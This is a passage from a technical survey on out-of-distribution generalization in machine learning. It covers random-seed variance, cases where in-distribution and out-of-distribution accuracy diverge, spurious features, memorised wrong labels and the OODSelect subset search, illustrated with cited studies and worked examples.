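These results are compatible with accuracy on the line, because a standard deviation of half a point across seeds on ObjectNet is far too small to affect the line fitted to models whose accuracies differ by tens of points. The seed matters more on the artificially altered pictures, but its effect is still modest compared with the range on HANS. The term "underspecified" therefore covers cases that differ greatly in practical importance.

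The paper also reports larger effects outside image classification. In one experiment, 100 BERT models predicted which person a pronoun referred to, and all scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ID test. The correlation between how strongly a model linked professions with gender and the share of women in those professions ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. In another experiment, 1,000 linear models predicted eye pressure from genetic data. Their errors on British people had a rank correlation of only 0.135 with their errors on people from other backgrounds.

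D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that retraining with new seeds is a conservative test, because it explores only some of the models that fit. Large differences between runs are good evidence of underspecification, but agreement between runs is weak evidence against it. For example, the CoinRun training levels did not determine which goal the agents should learn, yet the agents consistently ran right. Similarly, Abbe and colleagues' networks repeatedly learned the wrong function for two-bit parity.

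### When the random seed matters

Pre-training of language models looks more stable. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 training runs of Pythia, an open family of language models, using ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests was generally similar across seeds. They found only two outliers, both at the largest size and both with a sudden spike in training loss.

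The models agreed less on individual questions. Cohen's κ settled at about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On questions with four equally popular answers, two models with this κ would give the same answer about 62% of the time. So average accuracy can be stable across seeds even when the models answer many individual questions differently.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of Pythia models trained with different seeds. The models agreed most on frequent words and function words such as "the". On infrequent words, their predictions were further apart at the end of training than at the start, even though they had become more accurate overall. This suggests that seeds matter most where the training data provide the fewest examples.

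Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found much larger differences on a task that requires a new combination of familiar inputs. They pre-trained 278 small Transformers on geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The inputs identified the cities only by code numbers. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining four cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the OOD test mixed the two groups.

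The models' final pre-training losses were within 5% of each other, and their median ID accuracy after fine-tuning was 89%, but their OOD accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Low pre-training loss poorly predicted which models would be best. Only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that reached 30% on the OOD test. The fine-tuning seed usually had much less effect than the pre-training seed.

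Yang and Park trace the difference to the models' internal representations of the cities. Training two poor models to copy the internal activity of a good one raised their OOD accuracy to 28% and 27%. When they were trained to copy its outputs instead, their outputs became more similar to the good model's, but their OOD accuracy stayed at about 7%. Copying internal activity also worked on Pythia models with 160 million parameters, which reached 40.3% accuracy on an OOD task with two-step questions, compared with 25.6% in a control condition. So even in a model family with stable benchmark scores, the pre-training seed can affect what a model learns from fine-tuning.

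Seeds can also affect worst-case behaviour. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on handwritten digits until each reached at least 99.4% accuracy. For 100 digits, they tried to prove that no tiny change to the pixels would alter the network's answer. At one size of change, the proof succeeded for 54.3% of digits on average, with a standard deviation across seeds of 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy. A failed proof doesn't always mean that a harmful change exists, because the software had a five-minute limit, but the difference between these standard deviations is hard to dismiss.

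Some differences between seeds are only noise from a small test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 runs of fine-tuning BERT-Base, the smaller standard version of BERT, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but with an unlimited test set the standard deviation would be an estimated 0.21 points. Such noise could explain a difference of a point or two on a stress test, but not the range from 0% to 66% on HANS.

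The random seed therefore matters most when training can reach several solutions about equally easily and the test includes inputs on which those solutions give different answers. This was the case when Transformers trained to compute parity on shorter strings were tested on strings of about 55 bits. When training strongly favours one solution, different seeds lead to the same solution, whether it is right or wrong.

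### Would more varied data help?

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the agent's tendency to run to the end of the level and ignore the coin. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere. An agent that always runs to the end misses some rewards in these training levels, so the goal of reaching the end no longer fits the training data as well as the goal of getting the coin.

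But the original levels were already varied, since the game automatically generates different obstacles and layouts. From these levels, the agents learned to handle new ones but not to look for the coin. In a maze game with cheese in the top right corner, varying the cheese's position slightly was not enough either. Agents kept heading for the corner until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

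Camelyon17 shows the same contrast. Pre-training on ImageNet, which contains a huge variety of pictures, did not make OOD accuracy more predictable, but altering the colours of the patches did. More varied data help when they include cases where the intended rule and the alternatives give different answers, and someone usually has to know or guess what those cases are. This is easy for coins and tissue stains but harder for a language model with thousands of possible shortcuts, although McCoy and colleagues suggest training on a wider range of grammatical constructions.

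### Would larger models help?

The evidence on model size is mixed. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger Pythia models trained with different seeds became more alike late in training, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they began. This supports the view that small models exaggerate the problem. But in the 1,000-run experiment, BERT-Large's ID accuracy had an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points on an unlimited test set, about ten times that of BERT-Base. Because this is variation in ID accuracy, it reflects unstable fine-tuning as well as any difference in what the models had learned.

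D'Amour and colleagues found that BiT was twice as accurate as ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, but its accuracy varied more between runs. They suggest that as models improve, behaviour that training does not determine may account for a larger share of the remaining OOD errors. Two image classifiers are too few to establish this trend, and these two differed in their pre-training data.

Most of the language models in these experiments are tiny by current standards, because pre-training a large model many times is very expensive. van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters for this reason. They mention one set of ten runs at 7 billion parameters, but the intermediate versions are not public. Larger models may well agree with each other more. The CoinRun agents already agreed, however, and a larger network trained on the same levels would still earn full reward by running right.

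## Higher test accuracy, lower accuracy elsewhere

Two models with the same in-distribution (ID) accuracy can differ greatly in out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and a model with higher ID accuracy can have lower OOD accuracy. When this pattern holds across many models, ID and OOD accuracy are inversely correlated, and choosing the model with the best ID test score means choosing one of the worst for the new data. Spurious features make this possible in principle, but researchers disagree about how often it happens with real data.

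### A large search that found no reversal

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned more than 31,000 image classifiers, using nine types of network pre-trained on ImageNet. They tested each classifier on data like its fine-tuning data and on other datasets with the same classes, such as sketches instead of photographs. The datasets formed 172 pairs, each with one ID and one OOD dataset.

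On some pairs, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. On others, models with equal ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracy, no model did well on the OOD data, or there was no visible relationship. Higher ID accuracy did not systematically go with lower OOD accuracy on any pair. On average, the type of network with the lowest ID error (10.1%) also had the lowest OOD error (36.4%), and the type with the highest ID error (14.5%) had the highest OOD error (44.3%). Wenzel and colleagues therefore advise people who want better OOD accuracy to concentrate on ID accuracy.

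They accept that trade-offs may exist, but suggest that these are uncommon in test sets not designed to make models fail. The finding is based on 172 pairs, which makes it good evidence about networks fine-tuned in the usual way.

### Retraining the last layer

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for counterexamples to this and found some, which they report in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Their main counterexample uses Camelyon17, the collection of tissue slides in which the OOD data come from an unseen hospital. They took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each. They did this for every combination of ten new seeds and ten training lengths, from one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers.

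For nearly all of the ten networks, versions trained for different lengths of time tended to have lower OOD accuracy the higher their ID accuracy was. But the versions differed so little in ID accuracy that Teney and colleagues had to enlarge some of the plots to see the trend.

To cover a wider range, they also trained last layers in sets of 24 that had to differ from one another. The gradient of a classifier's output with respect to its input features shows which features the output responds to. If two classifiers respond to the same features, the dot product of their gradients is large. The researchers added these dot products, summed over all pairs in the set, to the usual loss:

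L = L_classification + 10 · Σ_{i<j} ∇g_i · ∇g_j.

Minimising this pushes the 24 classifiers towards different features. Some of them had lower ID accuracy and higher OOD accuracy than the ordinary classifiers. As ID accuracy increased over the wider range, OOD accuracy rose, peaked and then fell.

These classifiers show that the frozen networks contained features that worked better at the new hospital, and ordinary training did not make the best use of them. They are weaker evidence about the choices people normally face, because such a set of classifiers has to be produced deliberately. Teney and colleagues chose the number of classifiers and the weight of 10 because these settings gave a wide range of ID accuracies.

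### How a plot can hide the trend

Teney and colleagues then made the trend disappear from their own data by pooling all ten networks and plotting only the ordinary classifiers with ten passes of training. The points formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracy and widely varying OOD accuracy, as in some of the plots by Wenzel and colleagues.

Fixing the training length had removed most of the variation that produced the trend. Pooling the networks hid the rest, because different networks varied much more than versions of the same network. The OOD accuracy axis runs from 45% to 70% in one network's plot and from 65% to 90% in another's.

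Teney and colleagues also argue that testing many architectures adds less variety than it seems to, because different architectures often learn similar features and fail in similar ways. Wenzel and colleagues varied training length, but only across four combinations of length and learning rate. They selected these to include the best combination for each architecture, which is sensible for comparing useful models but leaves out most of the models that trade ID accuracy for OOD accuracy.

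Better sampling does not always reveal a reversal, however. The CIFAR-10 networks of Miller and colleagues stayed close to a rising line throughout training.

### Five more datasets

Teney and colleagues repeated the experiment on five other datasets without the method that forces classifiers to differ. They compared ordinary training with standard alternatives, such as balancing the classes. They trained with ten random seeds for each and recorded in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy after every pass through the training data.

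| Dataset | Task | ID against OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | Sort abstracts of scientific papers from another period into 172 categories | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Tell two kinds of bird apart against misleading backgrounds | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments, whatever group they mention | Trade-off after fine-tuning, almost none when only the last layer is trained |
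| WildTime-Yearbook | Classify school portraits from another period as male or female | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| WildTime-MIMIC-Readmission | Predict from hospital records of another period whether a patient will soon return | Mostly rising |

Teney and colleagues count the first four as inverse correlations "to different extent", but only the first two are clear. Waterbirds is also artificial. Its creators combined birds with backgrounds so that each kind of bird usually appears against one kind of background in training. The OOD score is the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, which is where relying on the background hurts most.

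The scientific abstracts are better evidence, since nobody planted a misleading feature in them. But part of that trade-off may arise simply because some categories become more common over time and others less so. A model that favours the categories that used to be common will do better on old papers and worse on new ones. Two of the methods in the comparison, balancing the categories and correcting for their frequencies, change how much a model favours those categories.

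Teney and colleagues also found inverse patterns in other researchers' published results, including results on three language benchmarks. The original papers had often not drawn attention to these patterns.

### Five patterns and what they suggest

With the falling line added, there are five patterns. Teney and colleagues connect each to a kind of shift.

| Pattern | Suggested explanation | Example |
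|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Mild shift: what helps on the old data also helps on the new | ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 |
| Vertical line | Underspecification: several features predict the old labels well, but not all of them work on the new data | Sketches to photographs |
| No clear trend | Underspecification on a harder task, where training often ends at solutions with lower ID accuracy | One camera-trap location to another |
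| Falling line | Misspecification: the features that give the best ID accuracy mislead on the new data | Camelyon17 |
| Low horizontal line | Severe shift: nothing the models learned carries over | Infographics to quick drawings |

They arrange the patterns from mild shifts to severe ones because they expect a larger shift to make more features spurious. They call this ordering informal, and it has two weaknesses. The pattern depends on the choice of models as well as on the shift, since Camelyon17 produced both a vertical line and a falling one. The size of a shift also matters less than which features it affects. In the Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues, a large shift leaves the ranking of classifiers unchanged if it weakens all features alike.

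### One stable feature and one spurious feature

A linear model with two features shows how the rising and falling parts fit together. It is a small case of the one that Teney and colleagues analyse. Let x₁ be a stable feature, and let the quantity to predict be

y = x₁ + ε,

where ε is noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The spurious feature is a noisy copy of the answer, x₂ = y + n, where n is independent noise with mean 0. Its variance is 0.25 in the training data and 4 in the new data. The relation between x₁ and y is the same in both.

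Suppose a model puts weight w on x₂ and 1 − w on x₁, which is the best weight for x₁ given w. Its prediction is

(1 − w)x₁ + w(x₁ + ε + n) = x₁ + wε + wn.

Subtracting this from y leaves an error of (1 − w)ε − wn. The expected squared errors are therefore

E_ID = (1 − w)² + 0.25w² and E_OOD = (1 − w)² + 4w².

| Weight on x₂ | ID error | OOD error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
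| 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.60 |

Up to a weight of 0.2, relying on the spurious feature reduces both errors, because even a noisy copy of the answer carries some information. Between 0.2 and 0.8, the ID error keeps falling while the OOD error more than triples. With enough data, ERM converges to a weight of 0.8, which minimises the ID error but gives the highest OOD error in the table. The two errors would therefore fall together in a study limited to weights up to 0.2, but move in opposite directions in one limited to weights above 0.2.

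With the weight that ERM chooses, the noise variance must rise above 1.5, six times its value in training, before the model does worse on the new data than one that ignores x₂. If the noise had shrunk, relying on x₂ would have lowered both errors. The theorem of Teney and colleagues covers any number of features and also requires a large enough change in the noise.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for regression with many features. Learning the spurious features can lower the ID test loss because they are correlated with the labels, but it does not help on new data in which the spurious and stable features are independent.

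### Fitting wrong labels

In the linear example, the spurious feature is enough to cause a reversal. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that the reversal occurred in their networks only if the networks also fit wrong labels.

The researchers first trained networks to tell whether a coloured handwritten digit was below five. The digit's colour was correlated with the answer. The training data came from two sources, in which colour matched the label for 35% and 70% of digits, compared with 10% in the OOD data. The researchers flipped some of the training labels and trained networks of many widths until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few labels were wrong, but lower OOD accuracy when many were.

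In the second experiment, about 400 networks classified satellite images into five classes of land use. For 90% of the training images, a fixed pairing linked the class to the region of the world, so region was a spurious feature. Each training label also had a 50% chance of being corrupted. The OOD images came from a later period and lacked the artificial link between region and class.

| Training | ID and OOD accuracy |
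|---|---|
| Region cue, correct labels, all fitted | Rise together |
| Region cue, wrong labels, all fitted | Inversely correlated |
| Region cue, wrong labels, not all fitted | Rise together, less closely |
| No region cue, wrong labels | Almost uncorrelated |

The networks in the third row had not fitted every label because the researchers stopped training early, used stronger regularisation or made the networks narrower. This suggests that the harm comes mainly from memorising wrong labels, not from their presence in the data. In this experiment, neither the region cue on its own nor the wrong labels on their own reversed the correlation.

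### Why memorising can hurt elsewhere

Sanyal and colleagues explain this with a theorem about linear classifiers. A few signal features determine the true label, and all other features are nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it. The shift changes only the nuisance features. A classifier that ignored them would be unaffected, so the theorem needs three conditions:

- The classifier gives a noticeable weight to each of the k nuisance features it uses. The sizes of these weights lie between τ and M.
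- On average, the shift pushes the nuisance features against those weights. The average push, weighted by the sizes of the weights, is at least γ.
- The classifier has only a small margin on the points it labels positive, meaning that their scores are not far above zero. The largest score, C, is at most τγk.

If the changes in different features are independent, with random variation of size σ, the shift turns any of these positive answers into a negative one with probability at least

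1 − exp( −k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²) ).

Suppose a classifier uses 20 nuisance features with weights of size 0.1, and the shift moves each feature by 0.25 in the harmful direction. This lowers the score by 20 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.5. If no positive point scores above 0.4 and σ² is 0.001, the exponent is −25, so practically every positive answer changes. With only ten such features, the score would fall by 0.25, and points that had scored well above 0.25 would keep their label. A further result requires only a share of the points, rather than all of them, to have a small margin.

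The signal features cannot account for a wrong label, so the classifier has to fit a wrongly labelled example using irrelevant details that set it apart. If 20% of labels are wrong, a dataset of 300 examples has about 60 wrong labels to memorise, and one of 3,000 has about 600. In simulations with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, Sanyal and colleagues found that more noisy data led the classifier to use more nuisance features and give them larger weights. Its OOD accuracy fell, but its ID accuracy rose because the extra data also helped it learn the signal and the nuisance features averaged out to zero in ID data. With correct labels, more data improved both ID and OOD accuracy.

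Sanyal and colleagues made the shift in their simulations unusually harmful by first training each classifier and then moving every nuisance feature against the sign of the classifier's weight on it. They argue that even a slight misalignment between shift and classifier is enough to make the correlation negative. But in their simulations, the correlation was negative when the angle between the shift and the most harmful direction was below 45 degrees, and it became more positive as the angle approached 90 degrees. The random shifts in the Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues are nearly always close to 90 degrees from that direction.

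The digits and satellite images are better evidence because their shift did not depend on the trained network. All the networks could learn the same spurious feature, so a change in that feature could lower the accuracy of many of them at once.

### Artificial cues and natural shifts

The satellite experiment used an extreme amount of mislabelling, and the researchers added the link between region and class themselves. On images from the same collection without these changes, Miller and colleagues had found that accuracy elsewhere rose almost linearly with test accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that such changes can reverse the correlation, but not that the reversal is common.

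In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) blame the benchmarks instead. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under these conditions. Most of the leading OOD datasets they examined still show accuracy on the line. They conclude that these datasets lack the harmful changes in spurious features that they are supposed to test for.

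*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) shows how large such a change may have to be. It compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, a method meant to find rules that work equally well across several training sources. In one of its text-classification experiments, a cue was correlated with the label in training.

| Test examples | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation |
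|---|---|---|
| Cue agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| No misleading or helpful cue | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Cue contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

If the cue agrees with the label on half the test examples and contradicts it on the other half, ordinary training is still more accurate, at 72.2% versus 69.9%. It becomes less accurate only when the cue is wrong on more than about 60% of examples. A test set in which the cue is uninformative would therefore not show the reversal, even though ordinary training relies on the cue much more.

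Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) mentions a natural example of such a cue: X-rays of collapsed lungs often show a tube inserted after the diagnosis. Salaudeen and colleagues are right that a benchmark without harmful cues cannot test whether a model avoids them. But their advice to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line selects for cases where ID accuracy is a poor guide to OOD accuracy. Results on those benchmarks therefore cannot show how often such cases occur in practice.

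*On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026) provides evidence from data without added noise or artificial cues. The researchers collected eight large datasets of the kind companies keep in tables, for tasks such as predicting flight delays, delivery times and bank fraud. In most of them, the test data come from a later period than the training data. They increased the training set from 10,000 examples to as many as ten million.

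With smaller training sets, ID and OOD performance mostly improved together. From around a million examples, more data improved ID performance but worsened OOD performance on several tasks when the researchers used ID data to choose a network's settings and decide when to stop training. Decision-tree methods were less affected, usually showing smaller OOD gains or a mild decline. The harm from more data that Sanyal and colleagues found with wrong labels can therefore also appear in ordinary commercial data, although more data helped on most of these tasks.

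### Choosing a model by its ID score

A validation set is held-out data, normally from the same source as the training data, used to choose between models, settings or training lengths. When OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, selecting for validation accuracy reliably leads to the wrong choice for OOD data. Teney and colleagues marked the points with the best ID accuracy and the best OOD accuracy in each run on the scientific abstracts and Waterbirds, and found a clear trade-off between the two.

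Selecting models by ID accuracy can also hide the problem from researchers. Teney and colleagues criticise a study that compared the OOD accuracy of only the models with the highest ID accuracy, because this excluded any model that traded some ID accuracy for OOD accuracy. In another study, every method scored 98–99% on ID data, which left almost no variation for detecting a positive or negative correlation with OOD accuracy.

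Using OOD data for validation often helps. When Rubachev and colleagues did so, OOD performance generally held steady or improved as the training set grew. Their validation data were also closer to the test data than the training data were. For flight delays, for example, they trained on 2016–2022, validated on 2023 and tested on 2024. The benefit also depends on how the extra data are used. Some recent models for tables make predictions from a set of examples supplied as context. Adding the validation examples to that context improved these models' results, but their OOD performance still fell as the training set grew.

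*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested models on new combinations of familiar attributes and found a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy in most situations. ID validation was still usually a better way to choose a model than OOD validation, although the models it chose were on average 9.26 points less accurate than the best available. Models that did well on OOD data had often failed to learn the original task properly.

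Wenzel and colleagues disagree with Teney and colleagues about ID accuracy, but their advice on validation is compatible. Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on other OOD datasets predicted OOD accuracy better than any ID measurement, and Teney and colleagues recommend tracking performance on several distributions. Without OOD labels, ID accuracy remains a reasonable default, because Wenzel and colleagues rarely found it misleading. For 1,000 labelled examples from the new source, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±4.3 points on one model's accuracy there, at 95% confidence. That is enough to detect a large reversal if the candidates include models from earlier in training and others with less than the best ID accuracy.

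## Reversals hidden by averages: camera traps and chest X-rays

Labelled examples from a new source show which model is most accurate there on average, but that model may do worse than the others on a large group of the new inputs. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such groups in datasets where in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy rise together.

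One of these datasets is Terra Incognita, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. The researchers trained almost 3,000 classifiers on pictures from three locations and tested them on 6,122 pictures from a fourth. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.89 over all 6,122 pictures, but −0.77 on 1,000 of them that the researchers selected, where classifiers with higher ID accuracy tended to do worse. Wenzel and colleagues found no reversal in 172 pairs of datasets, but they compared accuracy over whole datasets, so they could not have seen a reversal within part of one.

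### How OODSelect chooses examples

The search method, OODSelect, starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each OOD example. The entry Z_ij is 1 if model i classifies example j correctly and 0 otherwise. The researchers also measure each model's accuracy on held-out ID data. They then fix a number S and look for the S examples on which the models' accuracy has the lowest correlation with their ID accuracy.

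Nobody could check every possible choice, since the number of ways to pick 1,000 pictures from 6,122 has more than a thousand digits. OODSelect instead gives each example a weight s_j between 0 and 1, where 1 means chosen and 0 means left out. Model i's accuracy on the selection is then

Σ_j s_j Z_ij / Σ_j s_j,

and gradient descent adjusts the weights to minimise

corr(ID accuracy, accuracy on the selection) + λ(S − Σ_j s_j)².

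The correlation uses accuracies on the probit scale. The squared term penalises selections whose total weight differs from S, which stops the search from selecting only a few convenient examples.

The researchers use 60% of the models to choose the examples and 20% to pick the best search settings. They calculate the final correlation on the remaining 20%.

### Two groups that pull in opposite directions

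Accuracy can fall on most of a dataset and still rise on average. Suppose a new camera takes 250 pictures by day and 750 at night, and three models classify them.

| Model | ID accuracy | Day pictures | Night pictures | All 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 70% | 62.5% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 68% | 66.0% |
| C | 90% | 80% | 66% | 69.5% |

Model C is the least accurate of the three on night pictures, which make up three quarters of the total, but the most accurate overall. From A to C, accuracy rises by 40 points on day pictures and falls by 4 on night pictures, so the gain outweighs the loss. C is still the best choice for someone who needs one model for the whole site, unless day pictures make up less than about 9% of the total.

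The size of such a subset can also be misleading. Suppose that all three models score 75% on 600 of the night pictures, and 50%, 40% and 30% on the other 150, which gives the same night totals as in the table. The correlation with ID accuracy is close to −1 both on the 150 pictures and on all 750, because a correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, not how far it falls. A search for the largest subset with a negative correlation would therefore include the 600 pictures, even though all three models do equally well on them.

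### From 6% of the sketches to three quarters of the X-rays

Salaudeen and colleagues count a subset as reversed if its correlation is −0.3 or lower. The table gives the largest reversed subset they found in each dataset. The rank correlation in the last column uses only the order of the models, so a few very poor models can't dominate it.

| OOD data | Examples | Largest reversed subset | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
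|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments, other groups | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, objects in photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
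| Terra Incognita, new location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches after training on other styles | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The X-ray models classify each picture as normal or abnormal. Their training data came from four collections, and the OOD data from a fifth. On subsets of 10,000 to 30,000 X-rays, the correlation was between −0.97 and −0.99, and it reached zero at about 60,000.

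Salaudeen and colleagues write that their conclusions are the same with rank correlations. This is true for the X-rays and the online comments, but models with higher ID accuracy still tended to rank higher on the PACS subset and the hospital 5 subset. On the 1,000 camera-trap pictures, the rank correlation was −0.22 with a standard error of 0.18, which is weak evidence that the order of the models reversed.

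Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations do not support so strong a claim about the largest subsets. With a correlation of −0.46, the best model on ID data could still rank in the middle on such a subset, or even near the top. Salaudeen and colleagues are more careful in the NeurIPS abstract, where they write that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of combining different kinds of examples.

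### Could the search manufacture a reversal?

A search through thousands of examples could easily find a set on which in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy happen to be negatively correlated for a particular group of models. The best evidence against this explanation is that the correlation was also negative for held-out models, which OODSelect had not used to choose the examples. If OODSelect had only exploited chance mistakes by the models it used, the negative correlation should have vanished on the held-out ones.

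But similar networks make similar mistakes, so a random split might not separate the models enough. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with each family of architectures, such as ResNets, used only in the search or only in the final test. This changed the strength of the correlations but not the conclusion.

They also compared the chosen subsets with random ones of the same size. A random subset of 1,000 camera-trap pictures gave a correlation of 0.89, the same as the full set, so the small size of the chosen subset does not explain the reversal.

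Another comparison used the examples that models most often got wrong, to check whether OODSelect was simply finding difficult ones. The correlation on these was usually near zero. This is only limited evidence against difficulty as an explanation, because when nearly every model fails on every example, accuracy varies too little to correlate with anything. Larger sets of difficult examples sometimes showed a reversal, with correlations of −0.44 on the 7,500 hardest X-rays and −0.51 on the 500 hardest patches from hospital 5. Difficulty may therefore account for part of the effect in those datasets.

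The controls show that the reversals are real for new models of a similar kind. They don't show that spurious features cause the reversals, which wrong labels could also produce. On a task with two classes, a model that is truly right 70% of the time scores 30% on wrongly labelled examples, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 10%. A subset with many wrong labels would therefore show a reversal on held-out models of every architecture, even if the rest of the subset consisted of examples that favour no model.

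One result counts against this explanation. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models without fine-tuning, accuracy on the ID data and on the selected examples rose together, with correlations of at least 0.62 in every image dataset. Wrong labels should have lowered the scores of the more accurate models here too, at least if those models were reasonably good at the task. The researchers warn against taking the result as a sign of robustness, because both sets of pictures may have been new to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

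Running the same search on the ID test set would also help. Weaker models do better on some ID examples too, as Mania and Sra's dominance probabilities showed for ImageNet. If OODSelect found equally large reversed subsets in ID data, the reversals would be weak evidence about the effects of distribution shift.

### What the chosen examples have in common

In Terra Incognita, the selected pictures include partly hidden bobcats and pictures taken in infrared. The pictures OODSelect left out are more like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. Someone who works with camera traps could have suggested checking night pictures as a group.

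For the X-rays, the researchers could compare patient records. Models with higher overall accuracy did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and on those with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity. The selected X-rays also differed from the full set in patients' sex and race and in how often they showed support devices. A hospital could have tested these groups separately, and had reason to suspect the devices, since chest tubes are a known spurious feature. But the groups only loosely describe the selected X-rays. For instance, 68% of the selected X-rays had the label "Pleural Other", compared with 61% of the full set.

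Most of the other datasets have no such records, so Salaudeen and colleagues tried to generate descriptions automatically. They used a language model to propose phrases based on captions of the pictures, and a vision-language model to score how well each phrase separated the selected pictures from the ID ones. Some of the phrases make little sense. Those for the PACS sketches included "extreme weather conditions", and those for VLCS, which contains photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people, included "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers acknowledge that the method is unreliable, and they could not explain the selected tissue slides at all.

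The researchers do have evidence that OODSelect's choices are not arbitrary. It chose subsets of different sizes independently, and they overlapped more than random subsets would. But a search for unusual pictures would not have found these subsets. When the researchers selected the OOD pictures that CLIP represented as most different from the ID ones, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was often positive and sometimes stronger than for random pictures.

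A practitioner could therefore have guessed some of the groups but not the subsets. OODSelect finds the subsets only after someone has labelled the new data and trained hundreds or thousands of models.

### Can a benchmark with a rising line test for spurious features?

In their earlier paper on benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues say that datasets showing accuracy on the line are misspecified as tests for spurious features. Stanford HAI explains that on a misspecified dataset, models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on the OOD data. Such a benchmark gives its highest scores to models that rely on the spurious features it is meant to detect.

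A benchmark avoids this only if the spurious feature becomes harmful. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) gives two ways this can happen. The feature's correlation with the label can reverse, or its signal can become weak enough relative to the noise. A moderate weakening is not enough. In the earlier example with one stable and one spurious feature, if the noise variance rose fivefold, the benchmark would still favour the model that relied on the spurious feature.

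Coloured digits meet the condition. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a version with three sources, in which colour is related to the label at +90%, +80% and −90%. Standard methods had high accuracy on the two positive sources and poor accuracy on the negative one. Adding another source at −80% brought the worst accuracy much closer to the median. Natural examples are harder to find, and Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for events, such as a pandemic, that suddenly change familiar correlations.

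One weakness in the argument is that a rising line depends on the models as well as the data. If all the models in a plot rely on a spurious feature to the same extent, a harmful shift can lower all their accuracies without changing their order. Results on Camelyon17 show how much the choice of models matters. The 944 models in the OODSelect experiments gave a correlation of 0.99 at hospital 4 and 0.80 at hospital 5, whereas Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relationship on Camelyon17, and Teney and colleagues found an inverse one. Classifying the dataset as well specified or misspecified does not account for these differences between sets of models.

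### DomainBed and the case for keeping these benchmarks

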